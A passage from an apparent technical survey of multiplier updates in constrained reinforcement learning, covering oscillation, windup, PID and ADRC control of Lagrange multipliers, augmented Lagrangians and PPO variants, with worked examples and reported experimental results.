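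The order of the updates probably explains little of what happens in practice. In the example, simultaneous updates multiply the amplitude by √(1 + η_θη_λ) per step. If the product of the step sizes is one in a million, the amplitude takes about 1.4 million updates to double. Alternating updates prevent this growth, but the oscillation continues.

### The multiplier as a sum of past violations

Control engineering offers another way to look at the same behaviour. As long as the multiplier never reaches zero, the plain update adds up to

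λ_k = λ₀ + η_λ(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_(k−1)),

as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, spell out. Engineers call a rule of this kind integral control. Most industrial controllers, such as those that hold a boiler at a set temperature, combine up to three terms. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe the proportional term as depending on the present error, the integral term on past errors and the derivative term on anticipated future errors. Stooke and colleagues recognized that the standard Lagrangian method has only the integral term.

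The advantage of the integral term is that if the system settles, it settles exactly at the target, because a sum of errors stops changing only when the error is zero. If the multiplier settles above zero, the cost therefore equals the limit. But Åström and Murray assume in this argument that a resting point exists, and even if it does, the system may not reach it.

The disadvantage is that the sum lags behind the cost. It keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, even while the cost is falling. It peaks when the cost gets back to the limit, and by then the penalty is too strong. In a regular oscillation the delay is a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, because the integral of a cosine is a sine. The table above shows this delay, with the cost highest at time 0 and the multiplier highest at 7.9.

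Stooke and colleagues found the same pattern in DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot with 12 joints has to press buttons. With a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by about 90 degrees. The cost also oscillated in runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150, and the returns oscillated with it. Oscillation or a slowly settling overshoot appeared in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

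The 90-degree delay is good evidence that lag contributes to the oscillation, since random noise alone would not produce a fixed delay. It doesn't show how much damping the policy has, because a lightly damped system can also oscillate throughout a run if noise keeps disturbing it. Oscillation doesn't require noise, though. Lu and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method for 1,000 updates on a two-action problem with deterministic rewards, where the best policy takes the rewarding action 30% of the time, and the method's policy still oscillated.

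On DoggoGoal2, another task for the same robot, Stooke and colleagues found that raising the multiplier's learning rate made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. This looks odd at first, because Åström and Murray say that stronger integral action usually makes a system more oscillatory, and Platt and Barr report that strengthening the constraint sets off oscillations in a damped system.

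The undamped example suggests a reason. If the cost is at its limit but the multiplier is wrong by an amount δ, the cost will swing by δ/√α. With δ = 0.04, the swing is 0.2 at α = 0.04 and 0.1 at α = 0.16, where the period is also half as long. The swing is smaller because a faster multiplier corrects its error before the policy has moved far. So where damping is already weak, a faster multiplier has little of it to remove, and its main effect is to make the swings smaller. On DoggoGoal2, the faster multiplier also reduced the returns.

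### Windup and overshoot

Lag is worst when training starts far from the limit. Suppose the first policy has a cost of 100, the limit is 25, η_λ is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at 0. If the cost falls steadily to the limit over 40 updates, the violations add up to about 1,500 and the multiplier reaches 15. If the optimal multiplier is 5, the cost must then undershoot the limit by a total of 1,000 to remove the excess of 10. The cost cannot be negative, so each update contributes at most 25, and the agent spends at least 40 more updates under the limit, earning less reward than it could. With a limit of 5, removing the same excess would take at least 200 updates.

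Engineers call this build-up windup. It is more serious for costs than for a temperature, because the cost can exceed the limit by any amount but can never be more than d below it. The multiplier can therefore rise fast but only fall slowly. Zhang and colleagues (2026) report sharp cost spikes early in training and swings in the multiplier, and attribute them to forcing an unsafe initial policy to meet the limit immediately. Their method starts the target at the current cost and gradually moves it to the real limit.

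Windup can also occur in the negative direction. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPPID* that a pure sum keeps decreasing without bound while the constraint is inactive, although the correct multiplier is then zero. Suppose the cost stays 20 below the limit for 100 updates. At η_λ = 0.01, the sum would fall from 0 to −20. If the cost then rose to 10 above the limit, no penalty would apply for 200 updates. Projecting negative values to zero prevents this delay.

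Projection still allows overshoot. A robot that can barely walk may touch few hazards, so the multiplier stays at zero. As the robot learns to move, its cost rises past the limit while the multiplier is still zero. At a steady violation of 10, the multiplier needs 50 updates to grow from 0 to 5, and the policy breaks the limit throughout.

Capping the multiplier causes another problem if the program stores the running sum of violations separately and caps only the multiplier computed from it. The sum then keeps growing after the multiplier reaches the cap, and has to shrink before the penalty can fall. *BCPPO* (2026) avoids this by freezing the sum whenever the uncapped multiplier is beyond a bound and the latest violation would push it further out. The paper proves that the sum cannot grow during such a period, but does not prove that training converges.

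### Noisy cost estimates

The multiplier also accumulates measurement errors. The standard error in the earlier 20-episode example was about 4.5, so with η_λ = 0.01 each update adds a random error of about 0.045 to the multiplier. After 100 updates, these errors typically add up to about 0.45, unless the policy's response has corrected some of them.

In an undamped system, noise tends to make the oscillation larger. In the two-action example with alternating updates and both step sizes at 0.1, suppose the algorithm estimates p from 20 episodes at a time. The amplitude will typically be around 0.35 after 1,000 updates, even if the run starts at the solution and every policy gradient is exact. That is nearly enough to move p from 0.4 to 0.

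A slow multiplier averages out noise but lets violations last longer, while a faster one responds sooner but also follows random fluctuations. Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ on DoggoButton1. The slow cost oscillations vanished, but the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, and returns fell. With the lower rate and an added proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and returns remained high.

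## Damping the multiplier with feedback control

Stooke and colleagues added proportional and derivative terms to the plain multiplier update to reduce its lag. They left the policy step unchanged, so the method needs only a few extra lines of code.

### The PID update

After each batch of episodes, the PID update takes the measured cost and computes

g = J_C − d

rise = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

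I ← max(0, I + g)

λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·I + K_D·rise).

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, the method reduces to the plain update with step size K_I. The cut-off on I prevents windup in the negative direction, and the cut-off on λ keeps the agent from being rewarded for cost. With the cut-off on the rise, the derivative term resists increases in cost but not decreases.

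Suppose the limit is 25, K_P is 0.1, K_I is 0.01, the cost has been steady at 40, and I has reached 300. The multiplier is then 0.1 × 15 + 0.01 × 300 = 4.5. If the cost falls to 30 in the next batch, I rises to 305 and the multiplier drops to 0.5 + 3.05 = 3.55. With the integral term alone, the multiplier would have risen from 3 to 3.05, because the cost is still above the limit.

The proportional term also passes measurement noise directly into the multiplier. With these gains, the standard error of 4.5 from the earlier 20-episode example adds an error of about 0.45 through the proportional term, ten times what one update adds through the integral term. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the inputs. The proportional term uses a running average that keeps 95% of its old value and takes 5% from the new measurement. The derivative term uses a running average that keeps 90% of its old value,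 and it measures the rise over 15 iterations instead of one.

If the errors in different batches are independent, the 95% average shrinks their typical size to about a sixth. But twenty iterations after a sudden jump in cost, the average reflects only 64% of the jump. Heavy smoothing therefore brings back some of the lag that the proportional term was supposed to remove.

### Why the proportional term adds friction

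In the continuous-time model of the previous section, the multiplier now changes at the rate

λ′ = αg + βg′,

where α is the integral gain and β the proportional gain. By the chain rule, the violation changes at the rate g′ = ∇J_Cᵀθ′. Substituting both into the equation for the policy's acceleration gives

θ″ + (A + β∇J_C∇J_Cᵀ)θ′ + αg∇J_C = 0.

The spring term is the same as before, but the damping matrix A has gained a second part. This part is positive semidefinite, which means that it can never act as negative friction: for any direction v, vᵀ(∇J_C∇J_Cᵀ)v equals (∇J_Cᵀv)², and a square cannot be negative. The energy E of the system now changes at the rate

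−θ′ᵀAθ′ − β(g′)²,

so the proportional term removes energy whenever the cost is changing, in either direction. It doesn't move the solution, because g′ is zero once the policy is at rest. Stooke and colleagues point out that a quadratic penalty on the violation has a similar effect on the damping.

The proportional term adds damping only to movements that change the cost. If the Lagrangian curves upward in such a direction, the original damping is negative there, and β must be large enough to outweigh it.

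### Critical damping in the two-action example

The two-action example had no friction at all, so p swung between 0.2 and 0.6 forever. Take η_λ = 0.04 with a policy step size of 1, which gives the same α = 0.04 as before. With a proportional gain β, the equation becomes

p″ + βp′ + 0.04(p − 0.4) = 0.

Trying a solution in which p − 0.4 is proportional to e^(st) leads to s² + βs + 0.04 = 0. Its roots are complex, and p oscillates, as long as β² is less than 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. At β = 0.4 the two roots meet at −0.2. Engineers call this critical damping, the smallest amount of friction that stops the oscillation. Starting from p = 0.6 and λ = 1, the probability p then develops as follows:

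| Time | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.4 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7.9 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 15.7 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 23.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 31.4 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Too much friction can slow convergence. At β = 1 the cost never undershoots the limit, but it is still 0.06 above it after a full period of the undamped system.

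*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) analyses quadratic problems with equality constraints and finds the same range of behaviour. Changing the proportional gain can turn a divergent system into an oscillating, critically damped or overdamped one. The plain update cannot always reach critical damping, and in the two-action example no step size achieves it.

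Nobody can calculate the right gain for a neural policy in advance. If a unit change in a single policy parameter changes the cost by c, and the Lagrangian is flat as in the example, the critical gain is 2√α/c, but in a neural network c is unknown and changes during training. The right gains also depend on the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues chose their gains by hand.

### Acting before the cost reaches the limit

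Only the derivative term can raise the penalty above zero for an agent that has always stayed under its limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the integral term is zero, and the cost has risen from 15 to 20. With K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = 1, so the policy step puts half its weight on cost. With K_D = 0.1, the two terms would cancel. The proportional term is negative below the limit, so the penalty starts before a violation only if the derivative gain is large enough to outweigh it.

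In the equation of motion, the derivative term acts mainly as extra mass. Without the cut-off on the rise, and with γ as the derivative gain, the equation without a proportional term is

(1 + γ∇J_C∇J_Cᵀ)θ″ + Aθ′ + (αg + γθ′ᵀ∇²J_Cθ′)∇J_C = 0,

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The policy accelerates less in directions that change the cost. There is also a new force that depends on how the cost curves along the policy's path. If the cost curves upward, the force pushes it down before the violation has grown. If it curves downward, the force pushes the other way, and Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative method may be prone to instability.

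The derivative term acts like added mass rather than friction, so it doesn't damp the oscillation by itself. In the two-action example, using it without a proportional term makes p rise more slowly but leaves the swings at full size.

Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term on DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200. It removed the overshoot from both the plain update and an update with proportional and integral (PI) terms, and it slowed the cost's approach to the limit. In two other tests, they raised the limit after 5 million training steps, from 10 to 35 for a simple point robot and from 50 to 100 for a car that presses buttons. With derivative control, the cost overshot the new limit less and climbed towards it more gradually, which gives someone monitoring the system time to step in.

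### The Safety Gym experiments

The main experiments compared PI control with the plain update on four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1, with cost limits of 25, 50, 50 and 200. Agents trained without a constraint far exceeded all of these limits, so the multiplier had to reduce cost substantially. Stooke and colleagues varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude and combined each value with a proportional gain of 0, 0.25 or 1. They averaged four runs per setting.

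To score safety during training, they added up the violations over all iterations k:

sum over k of max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

An iteration under the limit contributes zero, so it can't offset an earlier violation. An oscillating run therefore scores badly even if its average cost is exactly d.

On all four tasks, PI control reduced this sum for integral gains below about 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On DoggoGoal2, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once K_I was above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high up to about 10⁻¹. This wide range of usable values matters because a user rarely knows the right one. PI control also reached combinations of high return and low summed violation that the plain update did not reach at any integral gain. Four runs per point is a small sample, but the advantage appeared across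 many settings and on robots of very different complexity.

Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower returns under a fast integral gain to the jumps in the weight on cost described earlier. At K_I = 0.1, a violation of 10 raises the multiplier λ by 1 in a single iteration, which moves the weight from zero to one half if λ starts at 0. When the weight is close to 1, the policy step almost ignores reward. The weight was steadier under PI control, which let the agent learn about reward in every iteration.

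### Forgetting old violations

PID control still uses a running sum, so it can still suffer from windup. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that the sum grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. They replaced it with a weighted average of past violations,

I ← I + w(g − I), with w between 0 and 1,

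in which old violations gradually lose their influence. After a long run of violations of 50, I is close to 50, however long the run lasted.

But this gives up the main advantage of an integral term. If the violation settles at a constant g, the average settles at g too, and the multiplier is (K_P + K_I)g, so a positive multiplier requires a permanent violation. For example, if the optimal multiplier is 5 and the two gains add up to 0.5, the cost settles 10 above its limit. The paper's pseudocode differs from this formula in that I can rise but never fall, so I climbs towards the largest violation so far and stays there.

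In the paper's experiment, which covers only one task, CarGoal1, the weighted version nevertheless met the limit and earned a good return, while ordinary PID control often violated it and had erratic returns. The full algorithm also deliberately overestimates cost for some actions and explores with the candidate action that has the lowest estimated cost. These safeguards may have hidden a remaining offset in the multiplier rule.

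### Why momentum makes oscillation worse

Sohrabi and colleagues kept the full sum. Their νPI controller smooths the violation in the proportional term,

ξ_t = νξ_(t−1) + (1 − ν)g_t,

and sets the multiplier to its initial value plus K_P·ξ_t plus K_I times the sum of all violations, cut off at zero. With ν = 0 this is ordinary PI control. Since Stooke and colleagues already smoothed their proportional input, the rule itself is not very new. The more useful contribution is an explanation of why standard optimizers do badly on multipliers.

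Many optimizers use momentum, which means that each step includes a fraction m of the previous one. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the common momentum methods are special cases of νPI. For the simplest of them, Polyak momentum with step size η, the gains are

K_I = η/(1 − m) and K_P = −ηm/(1 − m)².

With η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, K_I is 0.1 and K_P is −0.9. Because the proportional gain is negative, positive momentum strengthens the oscillation that a PI controller would damp. Adam also uses momentum, which is why the multiplier in the SafePO example kept rising after the cost fell below its limit.

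The νPI experiments are from supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Sohrabi and colleagues first used a small classification problem with a known optimal multiplier for every constraint. They tuned plain gradient steps, positive and negative momentum, Adam and νPI, and only νPI converged to the optimal multipliers. In another experiment, an image classifier could keep at most 30% of the weights in each layer. Plain gradient steps overshot and left layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, with a test accuracy of 84.1%. With νPI, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2%. As K_P increased, the overshoot shrank steadily until the model no longer met the limit, so a user can find a good value by bisection.

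This second experiment used no smoothing (ν = 0). In a third experiment, on fairness constraints, the proportional term amplified noise and made the multipliers unstable at ν = 0, but they were stable at ν = 0.99. Cost estimates in reinforcement learning are also noisy, so the fairness experiment is probably the closest guide to it.

### An observer and a moving limit

The most elaborate successor is the January 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, which uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It models the cost as an object that the multiplier pushes directly:

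J_C″ = f − λ.

Here f is the "disturbance", which lumps together everything else that affects the cost, such as the agent's progress on reward and changes in how strongly the policy responds to the penalty. An observer, a small calculation that runs alongside training, estimates f from recent costs and multipliers. If f̂ is the estimate and e = f̂ − f its error, then

e′ = −ωe − f′,

where ω is the observer gain. The error from a constant disturbance dies out at rate ω, while a disturbance that drifts at a constant speed leaves an error of that speed divided by ω. The multiplier then includes f̂ to cancel the disturbance.

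The second ingredient is the moving target mentioned earlier, a temporary limit r that follows the equation

r″ = −2c·r′ − c²(r − d),

with c setting the speed. Suppose the cost starts at 100 and is not changing, the limit is 25 and c is 0.1. The temporary limit is then about 55 at time 20 and 32 at time 40. The method therefore tolerates early violations by design.

Substituting the observer's formula into the multiplier rule makes f̂ disappear. With k_p and k_d as the method's own two gains, what remains is a PID update that tracks r instead of d, plus a correction of −r″. Its gains are

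K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_I = ωk_p and K_D = k_d + ω.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PID control is a special case of ADRC. Their algebra is right, but their method requires positive k_p and k_d, which implies K_P·K_D > K_I. The PID baseline in their experiments has gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, so K_P·K_D is 0.001, less than the K_I of 0.01, and the result doesn't cover it. Conversely, ADRC with a fixed ω is a PID update with a moving target. Its additions to PID are the temporary limit and a rule that recalculates ω from recent costs during training.

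Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC reduces the violation rate (the share of training episodes with a cost above the limit) by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. All three maxima match a single comparison with PID control, for PPO on the RacecarGoal task with k_p = 0.01, where the violation rate was 79.25% with PID and 20.43% with ADRC. This comparison is from a test of different gains and has no error bars. The paper's appendix lists the same three ADRC results for TRPO on CarPush, where the reductions relative to PID would be 47%, 48% and 30%.

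The results from five random seeds are a better guide. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate fell from 72% with PID control to 47% with ADRC, a relative reduction of about 35%, and the standard deviations were over 20 percentage points. With PPO, ADRC had a lower violation rate than PID control on all 12 combinations of robot and task, so its advantage over this baseline looks real. The results were mixed for off-policy algorithms. On RacecarButton, the plain multiplier update had a lower violation rate than both PID control and ADRC for DDPG and TD3.

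The PID baseline, however, used the same gains on every task. When Zhang and colleagues tried other derivative gains on CarPush, the violation rate ranged from 51% to almost 100%, and the baseline's value gave 67%. Tuning would therefore have narrowed the gap on that task. ADRC needs tuning too. With PPO on CarPush, setting k_p to 1 gave a violation rate of 86%, worse than both PID control and the plain update. Lower violations sometimes came with lower reward during training. For a hopping robot trained with TRPO, the average reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081, although the final ADRC policy scored higher than the final PID policy.

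### Steadier training and the final policy

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) report less benefit from PID control in *Sauté RL*. Their own method adds the remaining cost budget to the policy's input and aims to keep every episode within that budget. They used TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier as a baseline and compared it to ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian. PID control made training somewhat more stable, but they found no significant difference in performance, even after considerable tuning.

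| Task | Average cost, PID | Average cost, plain | Return, PID | Return, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 18.24 | 19.21 | 2.90 ± 0.60 | 2.96 ± 0.45 |
| Car robot | 13.72 | 16.65 | 2.91 ± 0.61 | 2.91 ± 0.47 |

These tasks leave little room for a better multiplier to improve results. Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit at roughly the average cost of an agent trained without a constraint. On the point robot task, the unconstrained agent's average cost in the same comparison was 16.18, already below the limit of 20. On a third task, a robot arm, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

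The two papers also measured different things. Stooke and colleagues added up violations over all of training, so every oscillation counted, while Sootla and colleagues compared average costs and returns, in which highs and lows can cancel. PID control can therefore prevent many violations during training and still produce much the same final policy as training without it. The case for PID control is stronger for a robot that learns in the real world, where violations during training cause damage, than for an agent that trains in a simulator, where only the final policy matters. Spoor and colleagues later compared the two updates in a much larger experiment of 2,480 runs.

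## Augmented Lagrangians and penalty terms

The classical remedy for these oscillations is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation to the Lagrangian. It dates from 1969, decades before PID control of the multiplier. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) note in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that deep learning practitioners mostly keep the plain Lagrangian and change the multiplier update instead, as Stooke and colleagues did. The two approaches are closely related, as the title suggests.

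### From a slack variable to an effective multiplier

A slack variable s ≥ 0 stands for the unused part of the cost budget. It turns the inequality g ≤ 0 into the equality g + s = 0, whose augmented Lagrangian is

J_R − λ(g + s) − (ρ/2)(g + s)².

For a given policy, the best s has a simple formula. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = −g − λ/ρ, and s cannot be negative, so

s = max(0, −g − λ/ρ).

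Belouadah and colleagues substitute this back, which removes s altogether. For a return to be maximized, the result is

L_ρ(π, λ) = J_R − (max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ²) / 2ρ,

and its gradient with respect to the policy parameters is

∇J_R − max(0, λ + ρg)∇J_C.

The policy step is therefore the ordinary one with an effective multiplier, max(0, λ + ρg), in place of λ.

Suppose the limit is 25, λ is 2 and ρ is 0.1. The effective multiplier is 3 at a cost of 35, 2 at the limit, 1 at a cost of 15, and zero at a cost of 5 or less. The penalty starts once g, the cost minus the limit, exceeds −λ/ρ. Here that is 20 below the limit, before any violation. Belouadah and colleagues call this early activation, but it is early only compared with a pure quadratic penalty, which starts at the limit. A plain Lagrangian with λ = 2 keeps a multiplier of 2 at every cost, so the augmented version penalizes cost less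 below the limit.

The classical algorithm, the method of multipliers, maximizes L_ρ over policies almost completely and then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + ρg).

The new multiplier λ equals the effective multiplier of the policy just found. At that policy, ∇J_R equals the effective multiplier times ∇J_C, so the policy is already a stationary point of the plain Lagrangian at the new λ.

In the two-action example, with λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the slope of L_ρ in p is

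1 − (0.5 + p − 0.4) = 0.9 − p,

so exact maximization gives p = 0.9. The next multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The slope then becomes 0.4 − p, and the next policy is the optimum, p = 0.4. Dual descent on the plain Lagrangian could not have stopped there, because at λ = 1 every p is a maximizer. The quadratic term gives L_ρ a second derivative of −ρ, which singles out one p and supplies the friction that the plain example lacked. A smaller ρ takes longer. At ρ = 0.1 the policy stays at p = 1 for the first eight rounds and reaches 0.4 in the tenth.

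The quadratic penalty alone never fully enforces the constraint p ≤ 0.4. Maximizing p − (ρ/2)max(0, p − 0.4)² gives p = 0.4 + 1/ρ whenever that is below 1, so reducing the violation to 0.01 requires ρ = 100. A penalty this steep requires very small policy updates. Adding a multiplier removes the remaining violation at a moderate ρ.

The penalty can also let the algorithm reach a solution that it would miss with the plain Lagrangian. In the earlier example of minimizing cos x with a limit on sin x, a limit of 0.5 gives the solution x = π/6. With the correct multiplier of about 0.58, the plain Lagrangian has a second derivative of −1.15 there, so the solution is a local maximum of the function that the algorithm is trying to minimize. The penalty adds 0.75ρ to this second derivative and turns the point into a local minimum once ρ exceeds about 1.54. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien use the general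 version of this fact: under regularity conditions, every strict local solution has a threshold for ρ above which gradient steps that start nearby converge to it, although nobody knows this threshold for a neural policy.

### Why proportional control has the same effect

If the constraint is an equality, g = 0, the cut-off at zero disappears, and the policy gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is

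∇J_R − (λ + ρg)∇J_C.

PI control adds K_P·g to the integral part of the multiplier. Call that part λ and set K_P = ρ, and the two gradients are identical. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods then produce the same sequence of policies. They write PI control in a different form, as "optimistic" ascent,

λ ← λ + η_λ g + ω(g − previous g),

but the differences add up over time to the current violation minus the first one, so ω is a proportional gain.

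According to Stooke and colleagues, proportional control gives the same benefit as a quadratic penalty without two of the penalty's complications. The penalty changes the policy's objective, and it adds a term ρg∇²J_C to the damping matrix that may act as negative friction.

The second difference is only one of notation. Their damping matrix for PI control contains λ∇²J_C, where λ already includes the proportional part, K_P·g. Expanding λ∇²J_C gives the integral part times ∇²J_C plus K_P·g∇²J_C, so PI control has the unwanted term too. The remaining difference is in programming, since PI control needs no change to the policy code.

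The difference between PI control and an augmented Lagrangian matters when the policy takes many steps per batch, as in PPO. PI control fixes the multiplier before the first step. An augmented Lagrangian can recompute its effective multiplier as the policy changes, using the stored actions to estimate the new cost. With λ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, a violation of 10 gives both methods a multiplier of 3. If the first few steps halve the violation, the augmented Lagrangian lowers its multiplier to 2.5, while PI control keeps its multiplier at 3. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore restrict their result to a single first-order policy step per multiplier update, and recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian otherwise. Stooke and colleagues used PPO in their experiments, so the result covers those experiments only approximately.

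With an inequality constraint, the cut-offs at zero can also make the two methods differ. Stooke and colleagues cut off the running sum and the final multiplier separately. Without smoothing and the derivative term, their rule still matches one policy step on L_ρ, provided the stored λ follows the plain projected update. The optimistic rule cuts off only the total. In an example with η_λ = 0.01 and ω = ρ = 0.1, the multiplier starts at 1 and the cost starts at its limit. If the cost drops 20 below the limit, both rules give a multiplier of zero. If it then returns to the limit, the augmented method applies its stored λ of 0.8, while the optimistic rule adds 0.1 × 20 to zero and applies 2. For inequalities, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien accordingly prove only that both methods converge to the same set of points. They also show that a larger ω reduces oscillation but risks ill-conditioning, where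 gradient steps make slow progress because the objective is much steeper in some directions than in others.

### Exact penalties and versions of PPO

A penalty that rises linearly from the limit can enforce the constraint without any multiplier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues built penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) on this idea in 2022. In simplified form, it maximizes

J_R − κ·max(0, g)

with a fixed coefficient κ. Optimization theory calls such a penalty exact, because a finite κ is enough to recover the constrained solution. According to Belouadah and colleagues, the condition for P3O is that κ be at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. The two-action example suggests that it should be strictly larger. With κ = 2, the penalized objective has its maximum at p = 0.4. At κ = 1, which equals λ*, it is 0.4 for every p from 0.4 to 1, and most of those policies break the limit.

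To choose κ, the user needs an upper bound on a multiplier whose value nobody knows before training. A large κ is the safe choice. Belouadah and colleagues used 20, but they warn that large coefficients amplify errors in the gradient estimate. The weight on cost also jumps from 0 to κ as the cost crosses the limit.

Dai, Ji and colleagues introduced augmented proximal policy optimization (APPO) in 2023. APPO keeps a multiplier and applies the slack-derived formula to PPO's objective. Its policy step uses max(0, λ + ρg), and its multiplier update uses ρ as the step size. Belouadah and colleagues report that APPO also has an exactness result for a large but finite ρ.

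Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use a simpler objective for robot control:

J_R − λg − (ρ/2)max(0, g)².

The quadratic term is nonzero only when the policy violates the constraint, so the effective multiplier is λ + ρ·max(0, g). Otherwise, the objective is the plain Lagrangian. The algorithm updates λ once per batch, outside PPO's inner loop, with a separate step size.

Ding and colleagues present this objective as an exact augmented Lagrangian and justify it with slack variables. But eliminating the slack from the full expression gives L_ρ, which differs from their objective below the limit. In the two-action example at λ = 1, the PPO-EAL objective is 0.4 for every p up to 0.4. The policy p = 0.2 is therefore feasible and stationary, the only conditions their exactness theorem requires, yet its return is only half the best return. For the theorem to hold, complementary slackness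 must be added as a condition. Their convergence theorem assumes that the limiting dynamics satisfy this condition and also requires the multiplier's step size to become negligible relative to the policy's.

An optional addition to the multiplier update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ g + k_d(J_C − previous J_C)).

Ding and colleagues call the new term momentum and k_d a derivative gain. But the term has the same form as the optimistic rule above, so it is a proportional term, and its sign is the opposite of ordinary momentum's. It acts like a second quadratic penalty that also adds damping below the limit, where the first penalty adds none.

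They compared the algorithms on four simulated tasks, in which each cost is the share of time steps where some physical quantity exceeds a threshold. In the hardest task, a four-legged robot had to walk within limits on joint position, velocity and torque. The table gives averages over the last 100 training iterations.

| | Position violations | Velocity violations | Torque violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
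| Limit | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% | |
| PPO, no constraint | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
| P3O | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 25.65 |
| APPO | 0.71% | 0.13% | 0.011% | 26.93 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.54 |
| PPO-EAL with extra term | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

PPO-Lagrangian meets all three limits here and earns within 2% of the best reward, so the quadratic penalty adds little. The PPO-EAL rows come from a single random seed. Ding and colleagues tried five seeds. Without the extra term, only the seed used in those rows clearly met every limit, and the average torque violation was 0.0084%, above the limit. With the extra term, two of the five did, and the average fell to 0.0042%.

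The advantage was larger on a task where a robot arm reaches for random positions. PPO-EAL scored 35.4, P3O and APPO about 33.5, and PPO-Lagrangian 18.7. Unconstrained PPO scored only 18.5, even though it could have learned any policy the others found, so the two low scores probably reflect failed learning rather than reward lost to the constraint.

Ding and colleagues also ran PPO-EAL on a real robot that fits a gear onto a shaft. It succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts, compared with 30% for unconstrained PPO, and the average peak force in successful attempts fell from 53 to 29 newtons. With the extra term, it fell to 21.5 newtons. These tests support training with a force constraint, but they don't show whether the quadratic penalty helped, because they didn't include PPO-Lagrangian on the same robot.

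### A guarantee for the final policy

Most convergence proofs for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for the final policy instead. In round t, the algorithm maximizes the augmented Lagrangian to within an error proportional to 1/t², then updates the multiplier.

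The main obstacle to the proof is that L_ρ is not concave in the policy's action probabilities. The proof therefore describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that it visits each state and takes each action there. The algorithm itself never computes this measure. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure because each is a sum of visits times reward or cost per visit. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set defined by linear equations, which require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. In terms of occupancy measures, the CMDP is a linear program and the augmented Lagrangian is concave, so a standard analysis of the method of multipliers applies. After T rounds, the final policy's shortfall in return and its constraint violation are both at most of order 1/√T.

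The inner loop has to find a near-maximizer for each multiplier. In the version for small problems, it stores a separate probability for every action in every state. Each step evaluates the current policy under the modified reward

R − max(0, λ + ρg)C,

moves each state's probabilities towards the actions with higher values, and projects them back so that they are non-negative and sum to 1. The modified reward changes with every step because g does, which rules out the usual proofs for policy gradients. Lu and colleagues prove that the error nevertheless shrinks in proportion to 1/K after K steps. Round t thus needs about t² steps, and all T rounds together need about T³. Since an accuracy of ε takes 1/ε² rounds, the total is of order 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. Halving the error costs 64 times as much computation.

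The guarantee also requires strong assumptions. Every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state, and the bound gets much worse if the smallest of these probabilities is tiny. The analysis uses exact values rather than estimates from sampled episodes. A second theorem covers log-linear policies, which compute each action's probability from a fixed list of features, but neither theorem covers neural networks. The second theorem requires the error from the limited set of features to be of order ε¹⁶, which for ε = 0.1 is 10⁻¹⁶ times a constant.

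On a small grid world, the method converged smoothly, while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. With PPO as the inner solver, it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots, so its advantage so far is the guarantee rather than better results.

### The dispute over stability

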